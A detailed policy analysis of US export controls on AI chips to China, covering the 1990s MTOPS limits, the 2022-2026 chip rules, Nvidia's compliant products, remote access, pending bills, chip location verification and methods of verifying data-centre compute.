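Export limits rest on the assumption that the specification in the rule tracks how useful a chip is for AI. The United States has set such limits on AI chips since 2022, and on computers for much longer. Each time the government has set a new limit on AI chips, Nvidia has offered a compliant product within about four months, and the government has taken a year or more to restrict that product. Even so, the limits have deprived Chinese developers of a lot of compute.

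### Computer exports in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government scored computers by their composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a single processor,

CTP = *R* × (1/3 + *W*/96),

where *R* is how many million operations it performs each second and *W* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one counted as two-thirds. The score of a larger machine was roughly the sum over its processors, with discounts for how they were connected.

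Anything above 195 MTOPS counted as a supercomputer until early 1994, when the limit rose to 1,500. The Clinton administration then sorted countries into four tiers. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third, which had these limits for exports without an individual licence:

| Announced | Civilian customers (MTOPS) | Military customers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
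| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. From mid-1999 it doubled about every eight months.

Officials were following the market when they set export limits. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and colleagues, whose studies informed the policy, used the term "lower bound of controllability" for the performance of machines that sell in such numbers, through so many dealers, that no government can track them. A limit below that level burdens exporters without stopping buyers. By August 1999, Apple was selling a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit then in force for military customers.

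Congress made it harder for the limits to keep up. A 1997 law required the president to wait 180 days after notifying Congress before raising the limit, which was most of the time performance took to double in those years. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

Buyers could also link many permitted machines into one powerful system, and in December 2000 Congress's auditors called the controls ineffective partly for that reason. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the new scores reflected little of their AI performance.

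The comparison with AI chips is imperfect. Mass-market products from many companies exceeded the old limits. Very few companies make the best AI chips, so a limit on those chips should last longer.

### October 2022: arithmetic and connections

The first AI chip rule, issued on 7 October 2022, applied to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. That measure was the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.

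Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives a score of 4,992. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different number format. The A100's connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 scores about 15,800, and its connections run at 900 gigabytes per second.

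The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. It kept the arithmetic speed the same and cut the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia confirmed this chip, the A800, in early November, a month after the rule. The government had warned the company about the coming limits in August, which gave it a head start. The H800, an H100 with the same cut, followed in March 2023.

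Regulators who want to add a feature to a chip have to wait for the three-year design cycle, but a manufacturer can get under an export limit in weeks by disabling part of an existing chip.

The limit on connections was meant to make large training clusters inefficient, but DeepSeek's experience suggests that it was a nuisance. The company trained its V3 model, the basis for R1, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the European Commission's approximation puts its training compute at 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To cope with the slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers restricted how many servers each token's data could be sent to and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. These workarounds took up perhaps 15 per cent of each chip and required a lot of skilled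 work, but DeepSeek still trained a strong model.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection test. It introduced total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length.

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the factor of two counts both operations. The A100 therefore still scores 4,992, as does the A800. The H800 scores the same as the H100, and all four chips now needed a licence.

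A limit on TPP alone would have encouraged buyers to use larger numbers of smaller chips, as computer buyers had done in the 1990s. The rule therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a performance density of 6.0.

The strictest controls cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

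Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside all of these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon covers 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's, so its density is 2.9. News of the chip emerged in November 2023, and distributors were taking orders by early February 2024, less than four months after the government announced the rule.

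For training, the density limit was much tighter than the 2022 limit. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. Each H20 therefore takes up about as much scarce manufacturing capacity as an H100 but provides only 15 per cent of the arithmetic performance.

The limit also covered a gaming product, the RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers with a TPP of about 5,300. By the end of December 2023, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version with about a tenth of its processing units disabled, which lowered its TPP to roughly 4,700. Ordinary machines had reached the limit again, but this time the government left it unchanged.

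### Memory bandwidth

Neither TPP nor performance density measures how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Connections to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
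| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |

Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch all the weights the model uses. If the weights take up *M* gigabytes and the chip reads *W* gigabytes per second, a single user gets at most *W*/*M* tokens per second. For a model with 70 billion one-byte weights, the limit is 57 tokens per second on an H20 and 48 on an H100, whose extra arithmetic capacity goes mostly unused.

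Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, since one fetch of the weights can produce a token for each of them. Every token takes about two operations per weight. With one-byte weights, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once the number of simultaneous users exceeds

*F* / (2*W*),

where *F* is the chip's speed in operations per second and *W* is now in bytes per second. This number is 37 for the H20 and about 295 for the H100. With several hundred users at once, an H100 could produce nearly seven times as much text, so on this calculation the H20 is a poor choice for a busy service.

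But a model also stores data for each conversation, which it rereads for every new token and which users cannot share. This data grows with the length of the text, so a reasoning model that writes tens of thousands of tokens before it answers spends much of its time reading memory, however many users it serves. Reinforcement learning has the same bottleneck because so much of it is inference. The same H20 chip therefore became more useful as developers moved towards long reasoning.

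Estimates of China's compute imports now depended heavily on how compute was measured. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 products in the quarter that ended in April 2025. At roughly $13,000 each, that is about 350,000 chips. They matched about 52,000 H100s in total processing performance (TPP) and about 420,000 in memory bandwidth.

The government's first rule on memory did not restrict the H20. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. It set a limit of 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of stack area, and a typical stack of the generation used in the H100 has about 7. But the rule was meant mainly to hold back Chinese chipmakers, and it covered only stacks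 sold separately, not memory already mounted beside a processor.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to limit quantities instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave most countries a total allowance of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced proprietary models. Exporters would have found it harder to avoid this kind of limit by selling weaker chips, because every chip uses up part of the allowance. Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster report that the administration formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026.

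In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, or any chip matching its memory or connection bandwidth, to China, 18 months after the rule that the H20 was designed to satisfy. The A800 had lasted about a year before it was restricted. By July Nvidia had announced another compliant chip, which used ordinary graphics memory instead of high-bandwidth memory.

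The same month, the US government said it would license the H20 after all. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products, and in September they told large technology firms to stop ordering the new chip too.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. A rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Published limits on complete chips now included memory bandwidth, but the limits were loose. The H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP and faster memory, falls well within them, though Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds them.

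The government relaxed the limits because it had changed its mind about how much China should have, so the relaxation is not evidence that the earlier limits had become unenforceable. A specification can go out of date for political as well as technical reasons. Chinese demand turned out to be small. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 licences granted in May had attracted little interest, according to Nvidia, and that sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

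### Remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to import. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. That advice, which predates modern AI chips, left a gap in every chip rule from October 2022 onwards, and the government took a little over four years to narrow it.

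The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, still regulates shipments of chips rather than their rental. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

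Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. Under Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, that many chips could perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a company just below the limit could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in under six months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same rented chips could train an equally good model in about two months by late 2027. The limit makes frontier training difficult but doesn't prevent useful training, and it will allow more each year unless the Commerce Department lowers it.

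The rule deals better with attempts to divide the work, because it adds up compute across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and operate as a unified whole. A company could still try to rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and combine them through low-communication training. It is unclear whether that counts as linking. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the aggregation method as subjects for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027. The limit also has the same main weakness as TPP, which is that it ignores memory speed. An H200 uses up as much of the allowance as an H100, although its memory is 43 per cent faster.

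Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers. The rule calls for "robust due diligence", which extends to indirect ownership (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Johnson also describes the scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Chinese company that reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. If officials can be unsure where the chips from such large deals are, checking who rents them will be even harder.

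Most of the four years was spent deciding to act. Drafting can go quickly, and the Commerce Department issued this as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual notice and comment before the rule took effect.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congress may soon take some decisions about chip exports away from the Commerce Department. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add three bills on chip exports to the annual defence authorisation act (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its version of the act on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senate Republicans agreed to include the bills in a large package of amendments, but the act then stalled until after the November elections.

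On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal says that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that negotiators could release the full text within days. The bills had not become law as of 5 December. Last year Congress dropped a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence act after Nvidia lobbied against it.

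The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of the three for export limits. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also addresses remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their chips are, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

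An 18-month ban that began this month would run until June 2028. Nvidia plans to launch Feynman that year, so Blackwell would be about two architectures behind when sales could resume. An expiry date at least forces Congress to look at the limit again. Without one, a limit that only Congress can change, or whose changes must wait for Congress, is slow to raise or lower, as the 1990s showed. The 30-day review is much shorter than the old 180-day wait and applies to licences, so it should do less harm.

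### The effect on Chinese developers

Chinese developers have the best view of the shortage, and DeepSeek has acknowledged it several times. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its developer service because it was short of servers. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, it attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to using less training compute than the leading proprietary models. These statements deserve some weight because companies do not usually publicize that a lack of equipment has made their products worse.

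Bogaart and colleagues report that a large share of the world's new compute is American, which is consistent with this account. This is partly because American companies have spent far more, but export limits that restricted legal imports to chips like the H20 very likely made some difference too.

The main evidence on the other side is the quality of the best Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, as in Cotra's example, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fourfold shortfall. A shortfall of that size could be a real effect of the controls, but it is much too small to keep a dangerous capability out of reach for long. It also doesn't measure the effect of chips alone, because Chinese developers already trailed before October 2022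 and some of their later progress may come from distilling American models.

Chinese companies had more access to compute than the export rules implied, because chips were smuggled into China and companies could also rent them legally. CNAS has estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged at the Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling happens. A well-enforced limit could therefore have a larger effect than any observed so far.

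DeepSeek's work on the H800 shows that Chinese engineers adapted to the controls. Some people argue that the controls backfired by forcing these engineers to become more efficient, but showing this would require evidence that DeepSeek would have made fewer efficiency improvements with better chips. Every developer gains from using less compute, and American companies were also improving their efficiency over the same years.

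The weak demand for the H200 is harder to interpret, because it may reflect Chinese industrial policy more than any lack of need for compute. Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and in January 2026 Chinese customs officials were reportedly turning H200s away.

The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run and how large its training runs are more than they have limited what its best models can do. The October 2022 rule contributed little to this, because the A800 and H800 kept all the arithmetic performance that mattered for AI. The 2023 limits on TPP and density did much more to restrict training, but they still allowed sales of the H20, which China could use for inference, just as inference was becoming the larger use of compute.

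## How quickly can chips already in use be made to report their location?

Nvidia's recent chips could probably start reporting their location within about a year of being ordered to. Location verification requires software and a few servers, but no new circuits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes it among the checks that the US government could put in place in about a year. A bill to require it has been before Congress for more than a year.

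### How a ping check works

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how quickly it replies. To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known site, called a landmark, pings the chip with a random number and times the reply. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. A valid signature shows which chip replied, and because the number was unpredictable, the chip cannot have signed it in advance.

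If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal covers *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip's distance from the server is at most

*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server timing it. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. A cautious regulator would use the 1,500 km limit, because microwave and satellite links carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond.

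An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore when they are in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light, or 26 through fibre. A chip in Singapore can reply in two or three milliseconds. If a busy network slows that chip's reply, the server can try again and keep the fastest result.

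Real networks are slower than the formula assumes, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* reports that Amazon's servers replied several times faster than Microsoft's when pinged from British Columbia in 2024. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips and well connected to them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation plan based on interviews with seven professors, gives a median error of less than 100 km.

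The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to an estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond in fibre would produce an error of that size. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the pings, but this would work only if the smuggler could copy the chip's key. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes too long. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access might extract the key. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified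 GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. The study requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that an outsider must be able to confirm the result, the result must be precise enough to show that a chip is in the wrong place, a smuggler must not be able to fake it easily, and regulators must be able to check again later, since chips can move.

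CSET compared five categories of method, including geolocation, which has three main types. Avellar and Grunewald rated the effectiveness of some of the same methods.

| Method | How it locates a chip | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping check | A server times the chip's reply | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Meets all four criteria | High |
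| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in a chip on request | Falls short on security | High, if requests are random and at short notice |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | Falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of equipment | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| GPS | The chip's server receives satellite signals | Falls short on security | Not rated |
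| Network topology | Software looks at which networks the chip connects to | Falls short on security | Not rated |

The two studies disagree most about mail-in inspections. A small random sample can expose a large diversion. If a buyer has diverted a tenth of a large shipment and an auditor asks for 50 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 per cent. But each request takes a working chip out of a server, and a smuggler with enough notice might get the chip back in time. Mail-in inspections look more useful as a follow-up to a suspicious ping than as a routine check.

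Physical inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers. A ping check would have been harder to pass, because a replica has no key to sign a reply with.

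CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how much pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result, but it depends on the model's assumptions about smugglers, and nobody has good data on how they would respond.

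CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave a much lower estimate of under $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years, about the price of 40 H100s. The two estimates are compatible if the servers are cheap and most of the money goes on keeping records and investigating suspicious results. CSET's judgement is the safer guide for budgeting a whole programme.

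The study also argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. A failed check is only a lead that someone still has to investigate. Checks make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling that would deter. Avellar and Grunewald add that ping checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers can most easily divert them.

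CSET recommends starting with a flexible rule that lets companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, which for now means pings or physical inspections. After a testing period, the Bureau of Industry and Security could mandate whichever method worked best or keep the rule flexible. This seems sensible because timing matters, and companies could start checking locations before the government settled on a standard.

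CSET also wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers. Nvidia currently provides the checking software for its own customers, which is the kind of conflict of interest CSET hopes to avoid.

### Technical and political delay

Most of the delay so far has been political.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
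| 2024 | IAPS finds that software-only checks are feasible in the near future | Technical |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule names ping checks as an option for some foreign data centres | Political |
| May 2025 | The government says it will not enforce that rule; senators introduce the Chip Security Act | Political |
| July 2025 | A White House plan backs exploring location verification | Political |
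| December 2025 | Nvidia announces its Fleet Intelligence software | Technical |
| March 2026 | The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the bill; a House committee passes a version with a longer deadline | Political |
| September 2026 | CSET publishes its assessment | Technical |
| 12 November 2026 | Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately called the bill's measures doable | Political |
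| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia says it will require Fleet Intelligence at some foreign cloud companies | Company decision |

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the source for the January 2025 entry, describes how certain buyers would have had to show that their chips were still in the approved country. The US therefore had a form of location verification in its policy before the Chip Security Act existed, but dropped it in May 2025 for reasons unrelated to engineering.

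As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton, the Chip Security Act would have required "chip security mechanisms" on advanced chips before export. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, these could include export certificates, software-based authentication and periodic check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The Commerce Department would have had 180 days after enactment to require location verification.

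The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows a year, though the department could act sooner. It also lets the department choose among several mechanisms, including a ping check. Rehman points out that another option, on-site audits, need only be "periodic", so owners might know when to expect them. Nuclear inspectors give short notice to avoid this problem.

The committee's text refers to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, so companies should not have to wait for new chips. But this wording makes a full year harder to justify, since the techniques would already exist. It could also let the department accept a method that CSET would reject.

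If Congress had passed the original bill immediately, its 180-day deadline would have fallen in November 2025, a month before Nvidia announced its software. If the bill becomes law this month with the one-year deadline, the requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, 31 months after the bill's introduction. Even if engineers needed the whole final year, passing the bill would have taken the other 19 months.

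### The feasibility dispute

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, recalled in an interview with *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

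Foster's recollection is weak evidence by itself because he supports the bill, Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But independent engineers had reached a similar view. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that the problem is "solvable with authenticated network connectivity". Companies already use pings to check which country holds their data. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also reported a demonstration of location verification on an H100.

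Nvidia's decision on 30 November leaves little doubt that a manufacturer can get cooperative customers to report their chips' locations. The association's word "untested" was better justified. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not say whether its software could prevent smuggling, and nobody has published a trial of the software against people seriously trying to defeat it.

Chip companies also had commercial reasons to resist. Nellis and Martina reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that American calls for location verification had led China's cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about backdoors in its products. Nvidia strongly denied having any, and software experts told them that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening security. Nvidia now has little business left to lose in China, which may have made the November decision easier.

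### What Fleet Intelligence covers

Fleet Intelligence is free software that data-centre operators install to monitor their GPUs. It estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Operators audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security can use the software's records to prove where their chips are.

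The software was optional for its first year. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. The 30 November announcement extends the requirement to all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, notes that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment.

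Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a small number for a year's work, equal to less than 3 per cent of the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times the number Nvidia says the software covers.

The new requirement should raise coverage, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when it starts, which chips it applies to or what happens to operators that refuse. The requirement does not apply to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, but this matters little because they are unlikely to smuggle chips. A bigger gap is that it leaves out foreign buyers that are not neoclouds, including any shell company that resells its chips before switching them on.

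Older chips are another gap. Voltgrid News reports that the signed replies work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. At recent growth rates, chips sold before 2025 will make up about a sixth of the total by the end of 2026. The share without signed replies is higher, because Nvidia kept selling earlier models after 2024. The demonstration on an H100 suggests that better software could let at least some older chips send signed replies, but until then smugglers have a reason to prefer them.

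Regulators also have to decide how to treat a chip that doesn't respond. It may be in China, but it may also be broken, in a warehouse, or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If a system covered a million exported chips and 1 per cent failed to respond for innocent reasons (both figures are invented), the Bureau of Industry and Security would have 10,000 false leads to sort through. Avellar and Grunewald describe the bureau's budget as small and its technology as outdated.

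Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Owners would then be unable to use a chip that didn't report its location, but a licence requirement would meet much more resistance than a location check.

### What a location does not reveal

A ping shows roughly where a chip is but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China. This objection is correct, and the Commerce Department wrote the remote-access rule of November 2026 to deal with the same problem. But the article goes too far in calling location tracking infeasible at scale.

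The Megaspeed case involves both problems. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that suppliers shipped chips to the company without a licence because on paper it was based in Singapore, and that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had committed to being its main customer. A location check could have flagged any of those chips that went to China, but not any that stayed in Southeast Asia while Alibaba used them over the internet.

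A ping also does not reveal what a chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, presents this as an advantage because the check exposes no models, data or computations. Under the bill, companies would hold the location records and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. These limits should make the check easier for foreign customers to accept. A treaty on training could use location verification to keep a register of chips up to date, but would need other methods to determine what the chips were doing.

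### Dependence on AI progress

A ping check uses a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. Better training methods do not change that limit, so the check depends mainly on chipmakers' willingness to include the keys and the software.

AI progress can still make the location check less secure. McGuire notes that on 2 December the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. If attackers could forge a chip's signature, a computer in Singapore could pose as a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. Manufacturers may be able to switch to a stronger signing method through a firmware update, but probably not on every chip already sold. Video inspections are more vulnerable, since owners could show inspectors AI-generated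 footage, as Avellar and Grunewald warn.

Algorithmic progress also reduces the number of smuggled chips that regulators can safely miss. Even if location checks had stopped 90 per cent of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, which is optimistic, 45,000 would have remained. If each was as fast as an H100, they could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in about 87 days on the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same chips could train an equally good model in about ten days by the end of 2028.

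## What can be verified at data centres without waiting for new chips?

Inspectors could be counting the chips in declared data centres within a year of an agreement. Checking what those chips compute would take longer, and the methods are still weak against an operator who wants to cheat. None of these methods needs a new AI chip, so they avoid the three-year design cycle and the wait for new chips to outnumber old ones. They do need access to buildings, cables and sometimes code.

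### Chip counts and hidden sites

Operators would first register the locations of their AI chips, and inspectors would visit to count the chips and compare them with the register. Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments could set up the register and inspections in under a year, and continuous checks on everything that enters or leaves a building in under two years.

Counting chips shows how much compute a site has, which limits how much training it could do. A count shows what the chips are doing only if they are switched off, as in Scher and Thiergart's example of chips lying in a stack on a table. An emergency halt is therefore the easiest kind of agreement to verify, but it is expensive because the same chips also serve ordinary customers.

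Counts miss any site that the operator leaves off the register. Governments can already use satellites to look for construction and for the steady heat of a working data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a site with 5,000 needs only about 6 megawatts, and hundreds of ordinary data centres have more capacity than that. On the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used, twenty such sites training together could perform 10^26 FLOP in 39 days, or about 51 days if spreading out the work made it take 30 per cent longer.

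Hidden sites are also getting harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same compute would need only 1.5 megawatts in three years. They conclude that governments should track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for buildings. That would work well for new chips, but it comes late for the millions already sold.

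### Power meters

A meter on the power supply is attractive because its readings never pass through chips or software that the operator controls. Inspectors can compare a building's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw, which may expose undeclared ones. Estimating how much computation the electricity powered is much harder.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy Nvidia A100 chips use per operation. The amount depends on the number format and even on the values being processed. A 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51.

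An operator can exploit that range by declaring some 16-bit work, running it on numbers that take little energy to multiply, and spending the difference on hidden 8-bit work. The verifier cannot object, because an honest run might have used the full 2.19. Each declared operation can therefore provide cover for up to (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or about 2.14, hidden ones. Uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when idle adds a little more. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the chip's capacity, the energy limit on hidden work, as a fraction of the same capacity, is about

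2.14*h* + 0.26.

Hidden work also has to fit into the time left over. An A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the time limit on hidden work is 2(1 − *h*). The verifier can rule out only hidden work that exceeds the smaller of the two limits. In the worst case, *h* is 0.42 and both limits equal 1.16 times the chip's entire declared capacity, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work up to that amount.

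This bound assumes the worst about every quantity. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. When they assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known chip settings, and added other restrictions, the worst-case bound fell to 0.059. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that would be 5,900 chips' worth of hidden work, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about 22 months, or in about two months across ten such sites. These figures are only a first estimate, because the experiments measured single A100s and used the chip's own energy counter instead of an external meter.

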